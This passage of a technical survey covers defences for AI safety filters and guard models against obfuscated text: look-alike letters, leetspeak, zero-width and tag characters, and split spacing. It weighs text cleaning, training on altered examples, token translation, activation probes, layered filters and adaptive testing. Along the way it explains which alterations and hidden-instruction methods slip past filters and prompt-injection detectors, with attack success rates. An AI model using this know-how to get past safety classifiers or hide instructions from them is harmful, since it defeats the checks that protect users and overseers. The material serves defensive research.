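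Reversing leetspeak is harder still. A digit can stand for more than one letter, so "fa1l" could be "fail" or "fall". A program can leave alone any string made up only of digits, such as 2026, but it can't safely convert every mixed string, because "MP3", "B12" and "H2O" mix letters and digits just as "sc0pe" does. Checking for mixed alphabets doesn't catch these substitutions, because Unicode treats digits as compatible with every script. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "Circ1e" passes as ordinary Latin text.

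The program should repair spacing before it reverses leetspeak. In "s c 0 p e", the zero stands alone and looks like a number until the program joins the letters around it.

### What cleaning recovered in tests

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports the most direct test on a content filter. The filter, also called Baszta, is a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters that labels text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its cleaning program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, repairs spacing, shortens repeated letters and reverses leetspeak. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers untouched.

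The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's predictions changed.

| Alteration | Predictions changed, no cleaning | Predictions changed, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
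| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning undid most of the damage from single changes without retraining, but it helped much less with combined changes, which an attacker could easily use. The program doesn't restore missing accents, so that row stays the same.

These percentages measure how many predictions changed, not how many prompts evaded the classifier. Each prompt receives five predictions, one per category, so 8.7% is about 226 of 2,600 predictions. A prompt that loses one label may still have another, and some changes may have corrected an earlier mistake. Because every prompt was harmful, the test also can't show how often cleaning causes a false alarm.

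Górski and colleagues call their measurement a "partly closed loop" because the cleaning program reverses alterations they made themselves. Three of the six alterations were also in Baszta's training data, which probably made the classifier less sensitive to them even before cleaning. The results show that the method handles known alterations, but an attacker who studied the cleaning program would probably have more success.

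Shill and Nandi found that cleaning can also prevent false alarms. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human writing. When they inserted zero-width characters into the human texts, one detector flagged 98.5% of them as machine-written, but after cleaning it flagged only 1.0%. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of all texts containing zero-width characters. But when an attack swapped words as well as letters, cleaning brought detection back to only 16–91% of its normal level, depending on the detector.

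The benefit also depends on the classifier's training text. Mady and colleagues tested detectors of AI-written text on original and altered documents, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cleaning the test documents raised detection from 79.5% to 94.5% for a detector trained on cleaned text, but only from 93.8% to 96.6% for one whose training text still included the alterations. The gains came from only two of the twelve classes of test text, those with look-alike characters and those with zero-width spaces.

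### Damage to ordinary text

Cleaning that works well in English can damage text in other languages. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) describes the zero-width non-joiner as very common in typed Persian, where it appears in plurals, compound nouns and verb forms. The paper also notes that in informal writing people often leave it out or type a space instead. A Persian filter therefore has to recognize all three spellings, and treating them as the same when matching may help. Replacing the non-joiner in the text itself is riskier, because it sometimes distinguishes one word from another.

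The zero-width joiner raises similar problems in other scripts. *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that machine translation software replaced joiners with spaces, which produced incorrect text in languages such as Sinhala, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers had to write a program to restore the joiners in the Sinhala text.

Suitable cleaning rules differ even between neighbouring languages. The text-processing library *grapheme-kit* (2026) removes both zero-width joiners and non-joiners from Tamil but applies different rules to Sinhala. The Marathi pipeline in *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026) keeps these characters where they affect a word's appearance and removes the rest.

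The Unicode Consortium's more general solution for identifiers is to allow a joiner or non-joiner only where the neighbouring letters make it matter, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. A filter could use this test to delete the joiner from the middle of "scope" while keeping the one in the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka". Emoji would need a separate exception, because deleting joiners breaks a family emoji into individual people. Graves recommends targeting the patterns used to encode hidden messages instead of whole categories of invisible characters.

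Deleting accents can also change a word's meaning, and it doesn't always produce plain letters. Gorman and Pinter (2024) point out in *Don't Touch My Diacritics* that Unicode doesn't treat the Polish ł as an l with an added mark, so the usual method leaves it unchanged.

Gorman and Pinter recommend converting text to one standard form but keeping the accents. In their test, making the encoding of Hindi text consistent raised a grammar-analysis program's score from 87.09 to 87.38. This small gain shows that light normalization can help with ordinary text as well as disguised text.

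Mapping look-alikes is the riskiest step for anyone who writes in Cyrillic or Greek. The Russian word сор, which means "litter", would become the English word "cop". A program could limit the damage by mapping only words that mix alphabets, but then it would miss the English word "scope" spelled entirely with Cyrillic letters. For a service with Russian users, classifying both the original and the mapped text would be safer than classifying only the mapped text.

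Many languages also mix scripts normally. Japanese combines three scripts of its own and often adds Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium's second-strictest rule for multi-script identifiers accepts Latin together with most other widely used scripts, but not with Cyrillic or Greek. The rule would still reject harmless names such as "Toys-Я-Us". If a filter applied it to whole messages instead of single words, it would also reject every Russian sentence containing a word in Latin letters, such as "iPhone".

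### Deleting, flagging or rejecting

A system that finds a suspicious character can delete it, record it as a warning sign or reject the message. The best choice depends on how often honest writers use the character.

Deletion causes users the least trouble when the character has no purpose in the text. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for scanned books, notes that text-recognition software sometimes inserts zero-width spaces by mistake. Rejecting such a document would block a user because of a software error. But deletion alone discards evidence that someone tried to hide an instruction in a message. The system should record the attempt even if the remaining text is harmless.

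Flagging keeps that evidence. Microsoft advises email defenders to treat tag characters as a strong warning sign because they rarely appear in ordinary mail, except in a few flag emoji. Flagging would work badly for decorative letters. *Data interference* (2025) describes look-alike characters as widespread on social media, where people use them like typefaces. Digits inside words are even weaker evidence of obfuscation.

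*Unvalidated Trust* recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned version, raising an alert when cleaning has removed control or format characters, and requiring approval when risky characters appear near code or database queries. It also recommends logging every deleted or replaced code point. Without this log, a developer can't tell an attack from a scanning error afterwards.

Rejecting text that contains invisible characters makes most sense where those characters have no legitimate role, such as in a command that an agent is about to run. It also suits a chat window, where the user can retype the message. It suits an email assistant less well, because the person who wants an email summarized usually didn't write it.

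AWS provides sample programs that delete tag characters before the text reaches the model. Customers can instead define tag characters as a "denied topic" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the AWS filtering service, which blocks or detects matching messages but doesn't clean them. They define the topic with a description and sample phrases, which seems an indirect way to find characters that a program can identify exactly by their code points. AWS tells customers to test this option for false alarms on their own traffic.

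AWS considers the damage to a few flag emoji a minor drawback of deleting tag characters. Its guide covers only tag characters and unpaired surrogates, so a developer who follows it still needs other steps for zero-width characters, variation selectors and look-alike characters.

### Why both need the same text

Cleaning the filter's copy of a message but not the model's can make hidden text more dangerous. With the hidden text removed, the filter correctly labels the rest harmless, but the protected model still receives the hidden instruction. This applies to the emoji technique that got past every detector Hackett and colleagues tested.

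Cleaning only the model's copy of the text can make an attack work that would otherwise fail. A heavily altered request may get past the filter but be too garbled for the model to understand. If the application then cleans the text, the model receives a readable version that the filter never checked.

Guidance from Microsoft and AWS suggests cleaning text before either the filter or the model processes it. Microsoft's central rule is "normalize before you match", and it recommends the same normalization before an AI assistant processes an email. AWS also cleans the text before sending it to the model. Neither guide explains how to handle cleaning steps that damage ordinary text.

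A developer can't send the same thoroughly cleaned copy to both the classifier and the model, because some of those steps change the meaning of ordinary text. A model that receives 25 in place of 2⁵ will give the wrong answer, and the number in "vitamin B12" shouldn't be turned into letters. *Institutional Books* handles a similar conflict with two levels of cleaning. The published text gets only gentle changes, such as NFC and the removal of zero-width spaces, while a heavily normalized copy is used only for internal comparisons.

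A guardrail could work the same way. The application would lightly clean the message and send the result to both the filter and the model. The filter would also classify a second copy with look-alike characters replaced, spacing repaired and leetspeak reversed. The application would block the message if the filter classified either copy as harmful. Errors in the second copy wouldn't confuse the model, because the model never receives it.

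Checking both the original and the cleaned text adds some false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in each form and the errors are independent, the combined rate is about 2%. The increase should be smaller in practice, because cleaning leaves most ordinary messages unchanged and they need no second check. With Shill and Nandi's small table, cleaning changed only 3% of unaltered English documents. Reversing leetspeak or processing messages in other languages would raise that share.

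A filter and a model that receive the same string may still process different text, because their tokenizers may clean it further. *Unvalidated Trust* therefore recommends testing whether the two tokenizers handle zero-width characters, direction controls and look-alike characters in the same way.

The application should also clean the prompt after assembling it. Joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not, for instance when the second begins with a combining accent that attaches to the last letter of the first.

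## Training and arranging filters to withstand altered text

Cleaning leaves some alterations in place, so the filter has to handle them. Developers can train it on altered text, change the tokens it receives, or apply it to something other than the altered message.

### Training on altered examples

The usual training method is data augmentation. A program takes labelled texts, randomly alters characters in some of them and keeps the original labels. For example, a harmless sentence containing "scope" is still labelled harmless when the word becomes "sc0pe". With enough examples, the classifier can learn to connect the fragments of an altered word with the word itself. Augmentation doesn't slow the finished filter.

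If the program alters only harmful texts, every oddly spelled training example is labeled "harmful", and the classifier can label these examples correctly without decoding them. Altering harmless texts at the same rate removes this shortcut, because the spelling then gives no information about the label. A lack of altered harmless texts in training could explain Granite Guardian's false alarms on harmless leetspeak.

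Fine-tuning a model on a few altered toxic posts can make it flag too many harmless ones. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on examples from their collection of altered toxic posts. Ten examples raised the share of altered toxic posts it caught from 51–73%, depending on the alteration, to 95–99%. But the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 2.7% to 30.6%, and training on 20 or 40 examples didn't bring it back down. The researchers hadn't altered these harmless posts, so the model was wrongly flagging more unaltered text too.

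Putting ten examples in the prompt instead had a milder effect. GPT-4o-mini caught 87% to 92% of the altered posts and flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones. In both experiments, however, a check of the model's interpretations showed that it often misread the altered words even when its label was correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets might work better.

Larger training sets work well against familiar alterations. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on data that included leetspeak, look-alike letters and zero-width characters. The detectors caught 96.5% to 98.8% of new attacks altered in the same ways. They also flagged 38% to 47% of harmless security-related prompts, although the best of them flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. The security vocabulary is a likelier cause of these false positives than the altered training text.

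Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that the researchers had written themselves, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Harmless training examples therefore need to resemble the messages the filter will receive. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), detectors similarly flagged at most 0.22% of harmless documents of the kind used in training, but a larger share of those from other sources.

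Filters trained on altered text can still need cleaning. The Polish filter built by Górski and colleagues had an average F1 score of 0.496 on unaltered prompts, 0.415 on leetspeak, which it had been trained on, and 0.296 on repeated letters, which it hadn't. Cleaning recovered about three-quarters of the average loss.

### Cleaning the training data can backfire

Cleaning the training data the way a filter cleans its input can remove the altered examples. Mady and colleagues found this problem when they built DeBERTa-ConPara, a detector of AI-written text. Much of their training data came from RAID, a collection that contains the same documents in many altered versions. Cleaning turned the versions with look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and extra whitespace back into the originals, and the program that removes duplicates then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained, and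 the detector had no examples of those three alterations left to train on.

The table shows how many altered AI-written texts the detector caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Training text | Cleaning at use | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | No | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Original, with altered versions | No | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Original, with altered versions | Yes | 96.98% | 96.98% |

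A detector trained only on cleaned text depends on the cleaning program to recognize every alteration. If an attacker uses a look-alike character missing from the program's table, the detector must classify an altered word without having trained on any. Training on uncleaned text supplies those examples, and cleaning the input when the detector is in use handles most of the remaining cases.

The detectors trained on cleaned text also had about 35% fewer RAID examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. It also uses only one training run per version, and three runs of one version differed by as much as 10.7 percentage points in overall detection. Small differences between versions may be due to chance, but a drop to 11% or 1% is much too large for that.

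More altered data brought little further benefit. Training on about six times as much RAID text raised detection on RAID by 0.55 points but lowered it by 3.42 points on another collection.

The main lesson, that developers should keep altered examples in the training data and clean incoming messages before classifying them, should carry over to safety filters because they use the same kinds of tokenizer and pretrained model. The percentages may not carry over, because a detector of AI-written text can draw on the style of a whole document, while a safety filter may depend on two or three words. RAID also includes altered versions of human writing, so an alteration doesn't reveal the label, as it would in a safety dataset that alters only the attacks.

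### Better handling of wording is a separate gain

Papers on "robust" guard models often address rewording, which requires different training from character changes. When Mady and colleagues added paraphrases to the training data, the best version of their detector didn't improve.

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, report one of the largest improvements. They added small trainable components called adapters to Llama Guard 3 8B. The first adapter corrects the vector x that represents each token:

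corrected vector = x + γΔ(x)

Here Δ is a small neural network, and γ controls how much of its correction is applied. γ starts close to zero, so the guard model's behavior is initially unchanged. After training on 600 examples, half of them attacks, average accuracy on attacked text rose from 3% to 94% on one benchmark and from 22% to 87% on another. The adapters added about 2% to the running time, but accuracy on unattacked text fell from 100% to 92%.

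These figures don't measure resistance to altered spelling. Lv and colleagues' "character-level" attacks append text to a request without changing its letters, and their other attacks replace words or rewrite sentences. The training examples also covered the same broad types of attack as the test.

Guard models can be surprisingly sensitive to wording even when nobody is attacking them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give the example of a guard model that rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. To reduce such differences, they generated paraphrases of a reply, chose a common target score p̂ for the whole group, and trained the model to minimize the average distance from it:

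loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

After this training, paraphrases changed the label 45% to 81% less often on average across six guard models. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of them and barely changed for the sixth. The improvement didn't extend to every new style. When replies that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently rated safe were rewritten in styles such as legal language or pirate talk, the label changed 10.0% of the time after training, up from 6.5% before.

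This method could use altered spellings instead of paraphrases. Training would then pull the scores for "scope" and "sc0pe" together in both harmless and harmful texts, which might avoid the false alarms caused by altering only harmful examples. Pinneri and Louizos didn't test the method on character changes.

### Translating the tokens

When retraining isn't possible, a defender can use the translation step proposed in *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), which leaves the classifier unchanged. This step first splits the text with a Unigram tokenizer, the kind that resisted the paper's attack, then looks up each piece in the classifier's own vocabulary. If a piece isn't there, the classifier's usual tokenizer splits it further.

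The researchers tested the defence on the six classifiers that their attack could fool. The percentages cover only texts that each classifier had caught before the attack.

| Classifier | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, BPE | 2.09% | 0.00% |
| Spam, BPE | 4.28% | 4.08% |
| Toxicity, BPE | 25.26% | 18.88% |
| Prompt injection, WordPiece | 11.90% | 0.17% |
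| Spam, WordPiece | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| Toxicity, WordPiece | 76.05% | 22.93% |
| Average | 33.09% | 12.63% |

The defence worked best on WordPiece classifiers, although the attack still succeeded on more than a fifth of the spam and toxic texts. It barely helped the BPE spam filter, where successful attacks fell from about 42 to 40 out of 981. Either the translated pieces still caused errors in that filter, or the attack was exploiting something other than broken words.

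Schulz and colleagues don't report how translation affects unaltered text. Each classifier was trained on text split by its own tokenizer, so the translated tokens may differ from its training data and cause new misses or false alarms. A developer would need to measure both before using the defence.

Resistance to this attack is also not enough reason to choose a filter. The Unigram prompt-injection detector resisted every attempt, but it caught only 35.6% of the unaltered prompts. The BPE detector caught 62.2%, and would still have caught about 61% after the attack.

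### Larger guard models

A larger guard model doesn't necessarily classify altered text better. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, tested Polish safety filters on 900 texts, then added 1 to 20 random errors to each, such as typos, missing accents and scanning mistakes. They trained both a small classifier based on the Polish model HerBERT and the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B on the same 6,487 examples.

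The small HerBERT classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.927 to 0.913, while Llama Guard's fell from 0.889 to 0.782. HerBERT has 124 million parameters, and Llama Guard has about 65 times as many. The score for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given instructions and one example per category but no extra training, fell from 0.841 to 0.542. These scores don't distinguish between missing more harmful texts and flagging more harmless ones.

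HerBERT probably benefited from specializing in Polish, since a similar classifier based on it did much worse on English translations. Adding a large amount of mostly machine-translated training data also lowered HerBERT's score on altered text to 0.879, but raised Llama Guard's to 0.814. The errors in the altered text were random, so a determined attacker might still do better against the small model. Even so, a service that works mainly in one language should test a small specialized model before paying for a large one.

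### Filters built on the protected model

Instead of making a separate filter understand more, a developer can use what the protected model has already worked out. As a language model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations, which represent aspects of the text's meaning. A linear probe turns them into a score by multiplying each activation h by a learned weight w and adding the results:

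score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The constant b shifts the score up or down. This calculation costs very little because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a probe that used activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks succeeded less often against the probe than against a very small separate classifier, and only slightly more often than against one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set every filter to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the probe's performance.

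A probe is attractive against altered characters because it reads the model's own activations, so it works from the same text, split into the same tokens. If the model recovers the meaning of an altered word, its activations may reflect that meaning, but the probe may need altered examples in its own training to recognize it. The published comparison measures resistance to jailbreaks in general, so it doesn't isolate the benefit for altered spelling.

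An agent may need to run a program to decode text hidden in invisible characters, so its activations may not reflect the message's meaning until the program returns its result. The probe therefore has to keep checking throughout the exchange, not only when the message arrives.

Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model through a web interface depends on the vendor to provide one. A probe is also specific to one model and normally needs retraining when that model changes.

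### Checking the answer and adding layers

An output filter doesn't have to decode the request. If someone asks for something harmful in leetspeak and the protected model answers in ordinary words, the filter can judge the answer. It can also correctly let through a harmless answer from a model that misunderstood the request.

This works less well if the attacker also gets the model to disguise its reply, for example by inserting emoji. Output filters also make ordinary mistakes. Before extra training, the six guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested labelled between 48% and 81% of the benchmark's replies correctly. A prompt injection also may not produce an answer that looks harmful. An agent might write a polite summary while forwarding a private email to a stranger, so the system also has to check what the agent does with its tools.

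Using several filters helps most when they miss different attacks. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 20% still do. Two small classifiers that rely on the same keywords tend to miss many of the same attacks. An input filter and an output filter are less likely to fail together because they check different texts. Each additional filter can also add false alarms.

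To save money, a system can run a cheap filter on every message and a larger one only on some of them. If the larger filter receives only what the cheap one has flagged, it can correct false alarms but can't catch altered messages that the cheap one missed. The system could instead send the larger filter any message that cleaning has changed, treating odd spelling as a reason for a second check but not as evidence of harm.

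At the speeds measured in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, 0.02 seconds for the small filter and 0.14 for the large one, a second check on 3% of messages would bring the average to:

0.02 + 0.03 × 0.14 ≈ 0.024 seconds

Running both filters one after the other on every message would take 0.16 seconds. An attacker could increase the average processing time by sending many altered messages, and messages with alterations that the cleaning program doesn't recognize would still skip the second check.

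### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most of these results come from fixed test sets, whose alterations the researchers chose in advance. If m(a) is the miss rate for alteration a, and w(a) is that alteration's share of the test, the reported miss rate is an average:

reported miss rate = sum of w(a) × m(a)

An attacker doesn't have to use the same mixture of alterations as the test. Suppose a filter misses 1% of texts under each of nine alterations and 60% under a tenth. Its miss rate on a test with equal numbers of each is 6.9%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth alteration can use it alone and get 60% of texts through. If the test leaves that alteration out, the measured miss rate is 1%.

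Training can widen this gap because developers usually train and test on the same known alterations. Reserving some kinds of attack for the final test gives a better estimate. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) did this with attacks that use decoy text to mislead a guard model. Two simple defences stopped every attack of the kinds in the study's training set but missed about 23% of attacks of other kinds. Even this sort of test uses a fixed set of attacks that nobody designed in response to the defence.

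In an adaptive test, the attacker can study or query the defence and change the text accordingly. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) argues that detectors which work against fixed attacks can fail badly against adaptive ones. Token translation is an obvious candidate for such a test. Schulz and colleagues don't make clear whether they repeated their search against the defended classifiers or only reused texts that had fooled the undefended ones. An attacker who knew about the translation step could target the Unigram tokenizer directly, as Chester did with Prompt Guard 2. Schulz and colleagues object, however, that Chester's altered prompts are often too garbled for a language model to follow fully.

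Attackers can adapt with very little feedback. In the *LLMail-Inject* competition, the team that benefited from light obfuscation could see only whether a defence had detected its email and which tools the model had used. The team had the most trouble with a defence that used a language model as a judge.

Reports of adaptive tests should state what the attacker knew and how many attempts each success took. A service that suspends accounts after a few blocked messages may stop an attacker who needs a hundred tries, but that limit does not protect the service if the attacker can download the same filter and practise on it privately.
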